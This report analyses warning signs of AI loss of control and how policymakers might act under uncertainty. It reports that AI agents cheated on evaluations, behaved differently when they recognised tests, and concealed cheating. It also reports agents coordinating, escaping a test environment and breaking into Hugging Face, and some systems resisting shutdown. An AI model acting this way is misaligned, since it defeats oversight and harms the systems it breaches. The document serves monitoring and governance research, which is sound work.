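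Concealment and outside computers are bottlenecks in this graph because the event requires both. But nobody sees successful concealment, so an assessor can only count failed attempts. Once an agent runs on somebody else's machines, there may be only days left to respond. Bypassing restrictions has just two arrows, but it is probably the best of the six to watch because it shows that something has already gone wrong while the developer can still switch the agent off.

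### What makes a sign useful

A warning sign has to appear early enough for someone to respond, and how early depends on the response. A developer can cancel an agent's credentials in minutes, while a parliament may need two years to pass a law. An indicator that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. To have a law in force by the time the indicator reaches a dangerous level, lawmakers therefore have to start at 1/64 of that level, when most people will still think it harmless.

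Somebody also has to be able to see the sign and be free to report it. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published. A warning system that needs the approval of the company it monitors is weak, even if OpenAI removed nothing important in this case.

False alarms are hard to avoid when the event is rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 quarters, 20 end in a serious escape by an AI agent. A sign that appears in 90% of those 20 and in 10% of the other 980 gives 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in six is real. If the assessor waits for two independent signs of this quality, false warnings fall to about 10, but correct ones also fall to about 16, and about four escapes come without warning instead of two.

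Cremer and Whittlestone would rather watch too many early warning signs, which they call "canaries", than too few. This is sensible because watching takes little effort. But how many false alarms to accept when deciding whether to act depends on how much harm would come from acting on a false alarm and from missing a real warning.

The last requirement is that the sign be tied to an action. Anthropic has set itself a threshold, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it said it did not believe it had reached that point.

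METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company from inside. Its best guess was that progress in October was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. These point estimates put AI's own contribution at about 1.8 times, just below the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, concluded from the same evidence that the company had probably crossed it. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. A threshold therefore needs a rule for estimates whose range includes it, and someone other than the developer who can apply that rule.

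### METR's time horizon

The best-known indicator of what AI agents can do is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The 80% version is the one that forecasters underestimated in spring 2026. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It has the model attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

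p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t the time a human needs, H the 50% horizon, and b a measure of how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a task takes exactly H, the chance is one half.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent works alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. METR's human testers come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what an experienced employee could.

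METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first four values in the table below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the other two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
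|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours (confidence interval 5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on the treatment of cheating |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because only five of its 228 tasks take at least that long. Suppose Mythos Preview's horizon is exactly 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, which makes b about 0.84. The curve then predicts that it solves 2.5 of five 16-hour tasks. A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same b would solve 3.4, only about one more. Results on shorter tasks narrow the range somewhat, but only if the curve keeps its shape at lengths where there are hardly any tasks to test it.

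METR (2026) anticipated this problem in January, when it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but within four months a model had exceeded what the new set could measure. Errors in the human completion times add to the problem. In March, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for them might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, with a possible range of zero to 60%, and perhaps raise their 80% horizons by about 20%.

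METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its usual setup. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR didn't consider any of the resulting time-horizon estimates reliable.

For someone worried about loss of control, the choice of tasks matters more than the ceiling. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the measure is almost no help in judging whether AI will cause the upheavals people infer from it, partly because the tasks are so unrealistic. He cites METR's admission that none of them involves other autonomous agents. His view seems too harsh, since the measure has tracked a real improvement for years. But the lack of tasks involving other agents is a serious gap, because agents that work together are one of the milestones in the graph above.

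Results also vary by field. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) puts horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision 40 to 100 times lower than those for software tasks.

A measure's popularity can also make it less reliable. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies trying to outdo one another on time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours, only 14 tasks covered that range and their topics were public, so a company could have trained its models for those tasks, perhaps without meaning to.

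### What to do when an indicator reaches its ceiling

The assessor should first report the result as a lower bound, such as "at least 16 hours". A trend line drawn through a point at exactly 16 hours would suggest that progress had slowed, when the test had only reached the limit of what it could measure.

Adding harder tasks is the obvious remedy, but it takes a lot of human work. Twenty tasks of 40 hours each, with three human attempts per task, would take 60 working weeks. METR nevertheless added harder tasks in November 2026, including some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff rated the results. Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Graded ratings can show such a change,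 which a count of useful designs would have missed.

The assessor can also switch to a different kind of measure. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 and used five tasks to judge whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One was a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR has used a version of this contest to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Because the budget can always be raised, the measure can keep tracking progress after models outgrow a fixed list of tasks, though METR's figure for the cost of human work is very uncertain.

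Records of real work are another source. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below the best test results, although the models and tasks differ. Because OpenAI is reporting on its own work, an outsider should check a sample.

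When assessors replace one measure with another, they should run both on several of the same models. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a jump in the series comes from the models or from the change of measure.

### When models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, can hide both dangerous capabilities and bad behaviour. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 5% of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises half of all tests, evaluators will see violations in 2.5% of them. If a later version recognises 90%, they will see violations in 0.5%. The measured violation rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the agent's behaviour in real use is the same.

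A fall in detected misbehaviour can therefore be good news or a warning. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from how obvious the model's cheating was, because more serious problems would presumably be noticed too. But it said it could become more worried if future models showed much less of this behaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Evaluators have ways to tell the two apart, though none is conclusive. One is to read a model's chain of thought, the text it produces while working on a problem, for signs that it is treating the task as a possible test. OpenAI gave METR access to the unedited text for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, this text may omit some of what influences the model's answer, and training a model not to mention tests would remove the sign without removing its ability to detect them.

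Evaluators can also make tests more realistic and compare the results with records from ordinary use. If violations are rare in tests but common in use, the test results should not be treated as reassuring. An assessor should ask for both violation rates, along with the share of tests that the model appeared to recognise as tests.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test case

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents between May and July 2026 allow a partial check on all this. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They bypassed restrictions, coordinated and tried to hide their cheating.

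That covers much of the small graph for loss of control, but the graph did not predict the incident, because its milestones were chosen after the incident was known. A fair test would use a graph that experts drew in 2025.

At least two signs were public before OpenAI disclosed the incident. On 26 June, METR published its finding about cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitoring had also caught the behaviour, and the company had told METR. Some of the activity in the incident was already under way by 26 June, so the finding could at best serve as a warning of the later part. Because it concerned one model on software tasks, it was evidence of a tendency to cheat but hardly a basis for predicting a break-in.

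The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its preliminary report in early July. Rudaw quotes the panel as saying there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and reports that evidence of violations was growing and that some systems had resisted being shut down.

The developer, an outside evaluator and a scientific panel had each seen something relevant, but their observations were incomplete as warning signs. No public rule seems to have tied a particular rate of cheating to an action such as closer supervision or less network access. METR also seems, in hindsight, to have been too comfortable about obvious misbehaviour. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's later brief, which lists monitoring among the safeguards that failed, along with network isolation,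 credential handling and the response. The widely watched time horizon could not have revealed that agents would cooperate, because each of its tasks involves only one agent.

Afterwards, developers paused some of their training and testing. OpenAI reports that its researchers spent 77% more documented working weeks on safety and alignment in September than in January, and that this growth sped up after its response to the incident. On 21 September, 22 countries signed a declaration that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which The Indian Express describes as separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents, gave outsiders a view of three unreleased models. Such access is useful for early warning because public models can lag months behind those a company uses internally.

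### The UN panel's three conditions

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), on the same day as the declaration. In it, the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio names three conditions for loss of control: the system has a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), it is able to pursue that goal, and its surroundings let it do so. Bengio says all three came together in a real system that summer.

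The conditions are a good check on a list of warning signs, because most published indicators, including the time horizon and nearly all tests of knowledge and skill, cover only capability. An assessor could also track goals by measuring how often agents cheat or conceal their actions, and the environment by counting the agents that run without supervision and recording what access they have. Developers and their customers hold nearly all of the data on access, so an outside assessor may first have to ask for a rule requiring them to report it.

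The brief also distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. A system that fails because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as it becomes more capable, but more capability can make the problem worse when a system's actions consistently serve a goal that nobody gave it. In the panel's view, the agents' goal was to cheat on an evaluation, and they got into real systems to achieve it.

The panel calls neglected basic cybersecurity the default interpretation of the incident and its immediate lesson. It worries more that agents may acquire their own goals from the way developers now train them, and then break safety rules on purpose and hide what they do. Which signs to watch depends on which explanation is right. If weak security was the main cause, better isolation should make such incidents rarer even as agents improve. But if the main cause was training, agents should keep trying to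 break the rules even behind better barriers, so developers need to count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

The panel doesn't predict severe loss of control, and the brief gives no probability or date for it. The panel also doesn't accept this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It argues that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. Readers who want a decision may find this unsatisfying, since both a supporter and an opponent of strict rules could quote it, but one incident can't support much more. It shows that the three conditions can occur together, but provides very little evidence of how often they do. Estimating that would require knowing how many agent runs took place without trouble and how many incidents went unreported.

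The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. If five companies each found one case a year of agents exchanging messages between separate runs, each might attribute it to a local fault. An office that received all five reports could see that agents from different developers were doing the same thing and ask other companies to search their records for it.

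## Deciding whether to act before the evidence is complete

Someone has to decide whether a warning justifies action. Lawyers, economists and technology scholars have proposed several rules for making this decision. None works in every situation, and some fail in the cases that worry people about AI.

### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, the best-known rule for acting on incomplete evidence, has a weak and a strong form. Governments adopted a weak form in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Scientists, officials, lawyers and activists who met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, endorsed a strong form in 1998. They thought people should take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established,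 and that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof.

Under the weak form, a minister could not refuse to pay for tests of AI agents merely because nobody has proved that agents will escape control. Almost everyone can agree with that, mainly because it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough or how much the tests may cost. The strong form would require a developer to show, before training a new model, that people will be able to control it.

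In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objects that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so a consistent regulator would have to forbid all of them. A halt to AI research might delay new medicines or leave hospitals with weaker defences against hackers, and nobody can prove that it would be harmless. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at one danger at a time. They fear losses more than they value gains, and they overlook how likely a disaster is when they can picture it vividly.

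A defender could answer that these risks differ in size, because people can resume delayed medical research but can't recover from extinction. This is a good answer, but it relies on comparing how large and how likely the harms are, which the strong form was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Expected loss

The obvious way to make that comparison is to multiply the probability of a harm by its size. A measure is then worth taking if it prevents more expected loss than it costs. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015) note that people usually reserve the precautionary principle for problems without reliable numbers. They recast it as a comparison between missing a real threat and acting on a false alarm. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, one should act as soon as the probability of a real threat exceeds 1%. On this view, precaution follows from minimizing expected loss when misses are much worse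 than false alarms.

Basing the decision on expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, has two problems. Someone has to estimate the probability, and experts disagree widely about the probability of losing control of AI. Very large losses also outweigh everything else in the calculation. If extinction counts as a loss of a quadrillion dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of it justifies spending up to a million dollars to prevent it, and the same is true of every other scenario with that outcome and probability. Some people therefore ignore probabilities below a threshold or cap the size of losses. Both fixes are somewhat arbitrary, though it is hard to see how a finance ministry could do without one.

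### The value of keeping options open

Expected loss is also misleading when people treat a decision as now or never. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of a natural area. People who leave a valley alone can still dam it later, but once they flood it, they can't reverse the decision. If better information is on its way, preservation therefore has an extra value, called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The French economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result, also in 1974.

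Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's trained parameters, which can't be undone. Publishing has a 90% chance of being safe and bringing a gain of 20, and a 10% chance of doing damage of 150. The expected result is 18 − 15 = 3, so publishing looks worthwhile. Now suppose a year of testing would show whether the model is safe, but the delay would reduce the gain to 15. The developer would then publish only if the model is safe, so the expected result of waiting is 0.9 × 15 = 13.5. This is much better than publishing now, even for a developer who doesn't mind taking risks.

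The result depends on what the developer learns from the year of testing. If it learned nothing, publishing at the end of the year would bring 13.5 − 15 = −1.5, and publishing at once would be better. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since people learn a lot about a system by building it and letting others use it. The usual compromise is to release a model in stages, first to a few users and on the developer's own computers, so that people learn from its use while the developer can still withdraw it.

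The same reasoning can favour delaying regulation because, as the OECD notes, the costs of a policy may also be irreversible. If a government spends heavily on an inspection regime for one type of model and developers then switch to another, it cannot get the money back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, compares the argument for preservation with the one Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck make for investors, who also gain by waiting before they commit money they cannot recover. The assessor therefore has to ask whether acting too early or too late would be harder to undo. This is easy to answer when the risk is a permanent loss of control, but may not be when it is a temporary failure of an AI agent.

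### Robust and correctable choices

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for cases in which people cannot agree on the probabilities. The analyst simulates each policy in many possible futures, looks for the conditions under which it does badly, and changes the policy to deal with them. The aim is a policy that does tolerably well in nearly all the futures, even if it is the best in none. A common measure is regret, the difference between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best policy for that future. The analyst still has to decide which futures to include, and that choice can determine the answer.

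Collingridge's own advice was to prefer decisions whose errors can be found and corrected quickly and cheaply. In later work he distrusted projects with huge units, long construction times and large capital investments, and favoured small steps and decisions spread over many people. For AI, this would mean preferring models that a company can withdraw, and giving agents credentials that expire. It would also apply to the rules, for example by giving a law an expiry date.

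People can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. An AI system that conceals what it does could also make errors slow and hard to discover, so the developer would wrongly believe that the choice was still easy to correct. Lobbyists can also more easily overturn a rule that is easy to reverse, whether or not it was a mistake. Collingridge's advice is probably most useful early in a technology's development, while the errors are still small.

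### Act now or wait for a warning

A small example shows how close the decision can be. All its figures are invented. There is a 2% chance that AI agents will cause a harm that costs 1,000. A government can act now at a cost of 5, which halves the probability. The expected loss is

5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15.

Or the government can wait and act only on a warning. If harm is coming, a warning arrives in time with a probability of 0.6. If no harm is coming, there is a false alarm with a probability of 0.1. Late action costs 20, because developers must change systems that customers already depend on, and it also halves the harm. The expected loss is

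0.02 × [0.6 × (20 + 500) + 0.4 × 1,000] + 0.98 × 0.1 × 20 = 14.24 + 1.96 = 16.2.

So acting now is slightly better. Doing nothing at all costs 20.

Modest changes in the assumptions can make waiting the better choice. If q is the probability of a timely warning, the expected loss from waiting is 21.96 − 9.6q, which falls below the 15 for acting now once q exceeds about 0.73. If the probability of harm is 1% instead of 2%, the expected loss is 9.1 for waiting and 10 for acting now. Someone who favours waiting may therefore accept that the risk is real but have more confidence in the warning system. This confidence needs justifying, because q could fall as models get better at recognising tests, and because whether a warning is timely depends on how fast a government can act.

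In this example, the government should respond to every warning, even though only about one in nine is real. Responding costs 20 each time and saves 500 when the warning is real, an average saving of about 55 per warning.

It is also possible to act early and still watch for warnings. Early action costs 5 and lowers the probability to 1%, at which waiting for a warning costs 9.1, so doing both costs 14.1. This is the best of the four options when the initial probability is 2%, provided late action still halves whatever harm remains. Even if a timely warning were certain, doing both would cost slightly less than waiting alone, 12.2 against 12.4.

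The arithmetic leaves out several things that people argue about in practice, including lost benefits. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, observe that restricting what AI can do blocks good uses along with bad ones. For instance, a model that refuses all questions about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists. A government that acts early always loses these benefits, while one that waits loses them only if a warning arrives, which happens in 11% of cases. If the lost benefits are worth more than about 1.35, waiting becomes better than acting now.

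The calculation also leaves out rivals. Suppose half the risk comes from developers in other countries, who ignore the rule. Early action then reduces the probability only from 2% to 1.5%, and the total is 5 + 15 = 20, the same as for doing nothing. The government would need some reason to think that others will follow. Bernardi and colleagues expect restrictions to become less practical as advanced AI gets cheaper and more people can develop it. They recommend also adapting society by making harmful uses harder, defending likely targets and preparing to repair the damage. If such measures cut the loss from 1,000 to 800, they would save 4 in expectation without anybody else's cooperation, though they would do little against a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make repairs.

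People also disagree about the probability of harm. Chatham House, the London policy institute, advises policymakers to label assumptions as such and work out what follows if they are wrong. The table applies this advice to the probability of harm.

| Probability of harm | Do nothing | Act now | Wait for a warning | Act now and watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5.5 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 1% | 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
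| 2% | 20 | 15 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| 10% | 100 | 55 | 73 | 42.5 |

Acting now and watching has the smallest worst-case regret, 6.4, which arises if the probability is really 0.1%. The other options have their largest regrets at a probability of 10%: 12.5 for acting now, 30.5 for waiting and 57.5 for doing nothing. But if the table stopped at 2%, waiting would have the smallest worst-case regret, and if it stopped at 1%, doing nothing would. An assessor who uses this method should therefore explain the choice of highest probability at least as carefully as the result.

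### How often early warnings have been right

An assessor could try to replace some of these guesses with historical evidence. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, which the European Environment Agency (EEA) published as two reports in 2001 and 2013, covers dangers such as asbestos and overfishing. It examines when the first credible scientific warning came and what the authorities then did about it, which was usually too little for too long. The second report, which has 20 case studies by IISD's (2013) count, adds lead in petrol and mercury poisoning.

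The cases in the first report were all misses. Its editors had asked industry for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but none of the suggestions were suitable. For the second report, Hansen and Tickner searched for such examples more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, drawing on their 2007 journal article with Krayer von Krauss, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They collected 88 alleged false alarms from the literature, much of it written by critics of regulation. They accepted only the four cases in which authorities had taken regulatory action and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the suspected risk did not exist.

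| Verdict on the 88 alleged false alarms | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| There was an alarm, but no regulation | 11 |
| The critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 |
| The measure traded one risk for another | 6 |
| Confirmed false alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their table doesn't fully support this. Among the 32 cases with a clear verdict on the risk, one in eight was a false alarm. If all the disputed risks turned out to be harmless, and authorities had regulated them all, the share would be 36 out of 64, or more than half. The criteria also make it easier to classify a case as a "real risk" than as a false alarm, since a false alarm needs strong evidence of no harm, while a real risk needs only a hazard and some exposure to it. Cox (2007) similarly complained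 in *Regulatory False Positives* that the researchers had used questionable criteria and labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they publish the whole list so that others can try.

How cases get into such a collection is a deeper problem. Maynard, in *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review with the same title as the report, asked how anyone could recognise a false alarm after the event. A company may drop a promising drug because of a worrying laboratory result, and the case then appears on no list because nobody will learn whether the drug would have hurt patients. Maynard thought some warnings had clearly deserved more attention, but noted that we cannot know how often regulators get things right. Precautions that work can also go unrecorded, because they leave no victims to write about.

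Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) argue in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that studying only the most visible risks produces a biased sample. They were responding to a book that compared European and American regulation and described a large shift towards greater European caution. When they scored a representative sample of 100 risks, that shift mostly disappeared. Nobody seems to have tested early warnings in this way, by following every warning scientists gave in, say, 1980. Until someone does, *Late Lessons* is good evidence that authorities often ignore sound warnings, but it can't supply the false alarm rate for a calculation like the one above.

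One confirmed false alarm began in January 1976, when twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new flu virus that resembled the one from 1918. One of them died. Several theories of the time predicted a pandemic, and President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but no pandemic came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme in December over a link to a rare nerve disease. By then they had reports of 107 cases of the disease, six of them fatal.

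At a meeting that March, one member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. This would have kept open the option of vaccinating people later, at a moderate cost. The committee never properly discussed the idea. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few others apparently considered it during a break and rejected it because distribution would take too long. They had a point, since in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began. In the terms of the example above, they thought q was low, but nobody worked out whether faster distribution could have raised it.

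Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do less lasting damage than misses because authorities can catch them quickly. This was true of swine flu but less true of food irradiation, another of their four cases. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968 and approved nothing new until the early 1980s, by which time a large body of research had found irradiated food safe to eat.

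### Asilomar

The pause on some early experiments combining DNA from different organisms is the standard example of restraint that people later relaxed. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other researchers published a letter asking colleagues to put off certain experiments, such as inserting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in the human gut, because nobody knew whether these bacteria could spread cancer. The following February, about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with safeguards matched to each experiment's risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene. Riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and the most dangerous remained on hold.

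The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. Its scientists also tested the fear by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to loosen the guidelines in the late 1970s and exempted most experiments within a few years, and the feared epidemics did not occur.

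Asilomar comes close to what Arrow, Fisher and Collingridge would have recommended. The full pause lasted about seven months, the safeguards were in proportion to the suspected danger, and researchers used the time to find out whether the danger was real. It is harder to say whether Asilomar was a false alarm. Recombinant DNA research is not on the list of 88. The nearest entry is genetically modified organisms, for which the evidence is judged to be still disputed. The original worry was probably exaggerated, but acting on it did little harm.

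The earlier voluntary pause was possible because only a few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and hardly any companies were involved yet. Researchers could also study the danger safely inside a sealed room. AI developers, by contrast, are competing for very large revenues in several countries, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so from a test environment that was supposed to contain them. A voluntary pause in AI development would be harder to start and, if one lab dropped out, probably impossible to maintain.

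Critics of Asilomar also complain that the biologists decided for themselves what to discuss, concentrating on laboratory accidents and leaving out biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans. Some local politicians were unwilling to leave the matter to the biologists. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months while a panel of residents reviewed them.

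### How much risk is tolerable, and who decides

The option with the lowest expected loss, which the calculations above are used to find, can still leave a risk that people would refuse to accept. In the example, acting now and watching is the best choice at a 10% probability of harm, and it still leaves an expected loss of 42.5. A regulator therefore often starts by setting a limit on the risk that anyone may impose on the public.

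Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared how the nuclear, food, drug and aviation industries decide whether to act before the evidence is complete. One method is a numerical limit. In the United States, the operator of a nuclear reactor has to keep the annual probability of core damage below one in 10,000, and that of a large release of radiation, which is worse, below one in a million. For critical aircraft systems, the limit is one failure in a billion flight hours.

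Britain's nuclear regulator relies less on numbers. The operator must reduce each risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, and the regulator judges every plant separately. Drug regulators weigh risks against benefits, so they tolerate side effects in a cancer drug that would keep a headache pill off the market. Their approach may be the most natural model for useful AI agents. A patient who takes a drug gets both the benefit and the risk, but the approach works badly when one group benefits and another bears the risk.

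Numerical limits depend on the choice of unit, even though they look more objective. A country with 100 reactors that each just meet the first limit should expect a damaged core about once a century. For AI agents, the natural unit might be a run. A company that makes a million runs a year and wants no more than one break-in a year has to keep the rate below one in a million. At 45 in 10,000, the illustrative coding agent would cause 4,500 break-ins a year. It is also hard to confirm such a low rate by testing. To be 95% confident of it, the company would need about three million realistic runs without a break-in, and the agents would have to behave in tests as they do in real use. Aviation engineers get around this partly by combining the known failure rates of individual parts, but nobody has such rates for the goals of an AI model.

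In all four industries, government agencies usually decide what is acceptable, and companies have to show that they meet the standard. Behrens and Özcan found that AI developers mostly set their own limits, under voluntary commitments with loosely defined triggers and responses. Some legal thresholds now exist. The main objection to self-set limits, which applies even to honest companies, is that a company may not bear the full loss it causes. Suppose a company is worth 100 and its model has a 2% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Since the company can't lose more than it is worth, its own expected loss is at most 2, while society's is 20. Any project that brings the company a profit of 5 would look attractive to its shareholders but leave everyone else with an expected loss.

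Experts have no better claim to decide. They can estimate how likely an accident is, but whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is worth taking for cheaper medicine depends on what people value. Chatham House advises asking whose interests an assumption serves and whether it represents everyone it will affect. It also proposes that an independent body weigh the risks and benefits of a planned AI system before anyone develops it. A parliament can set up such a body, but only its own voters can hold it to account for the result. If an agent escapes from a data centre in one country, people in another may be harmed without having had a say, and no international authority currently has the power to set a limit for all countries.

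An assessor can show lawmakers the options at several levels of tolerable risk, with the cost of each, and record which level a recommendation assumes. The assessor can't choose the level for them. In many industries, nobody asked for this kind of analysis until after a disaster. The US Congress, for example, passed its dam safety act in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam collapsed.

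## Turning the assessment into recommendations for developers

An AI developer's engineers need to know what to change and when, so advice to be careful is of little use to them. A usable recommendation therefore has five parts: a trigger (the event or measurement that prompts it), an action, an owner who has to carry it out, a deadline, and a check that shows whether the action worked.

"Take loss of control seriously" has none of these. Every developer would agree with it, and most could sincerely reply that they already do. To make it usable, the assessor has to pick one route to loss of control and write down what should happen there. For the software company whose AI agent fixes bugs, the result might look like this:

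| Part | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Every quarter, the company tests whether its agents can escape from a copy of their working environment. It has to act unless 300 runs show with 95% confidence that they escape in less than 1% of runs. |
| Action | Remove the agents' internet access and limit their credentials to one code store. |
| Owner | The head of security, who needs nobody else's approval. |
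| Deadline | 24 hours after the result. |
| Check | An outside evaluator repeats the test with 300 new runs. The restrictions stay until the agents pass. |

In practice, the trigger is a single escape. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no escape in 300 runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a clean result makes a rate of 1% or more unlikely. One escape in 300 runs is a measured rate of only 0.33%, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.6%. A company that wants to tolerate one escape would need about 475 runs to rule out a 1% rate with the same confidence. Recording this reasoning makes it harder for someone to argue later that one escape in 300 is nothing to worry about.

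Passing the test doesn't mean the agents are safe. At an escape rate just under 1%, a company with a million runs a year would still have almost 10,000 escapes. The trigger only identifies a problem so bad that restrictions are needed immediately. Agents that recognise the test could also pass it and escape later, so an escape in real use should count as a trigger too.

Companies sometimes publish goals in nearly this form. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one from February 2026. The company wanted, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to report them. A report comparing the two sets of findings would show whether the method met that standard. Anthropic says it completed the goal early, on 6 October. Readers can check that claim against the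 published deadline, but the goal names no individual owner and has a date instead of a trigger, and Anthropic did the comparison itself.

### Five forms of recommendation

Most recommendations to developers take one of five forms, or combine several of them.

| Form | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before training | Before the model exists | Nobody can predict a new model's abilities well |
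| If-then commitment | When a model reaches a stated capability | The company may measure too late or change the rule |
| Limits on access | Whenever an agent runs | They make agents less useful, so staff may relax them |
| Safety case | Before a particular use | The company may both write the argument and judge it |
| Outside evaluators | At any stage | They see only what the company shows them |

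Cancelling a model costs least before training. In an assessment at that stage, staff estimate what the planned model will be able to do and decide whether to build it. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants the law to require such an assessment before every new training run and before a company uses a model internally, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

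If-then commitments take effect only once a model has a given capability. A comment on the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a common definition: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays its work if necessary until they are. These commitments are popular partly because people who disagree about the future can agree on them. Someone who expects capability X in 2060 gives up very little by promising to have safeguards ready for it.

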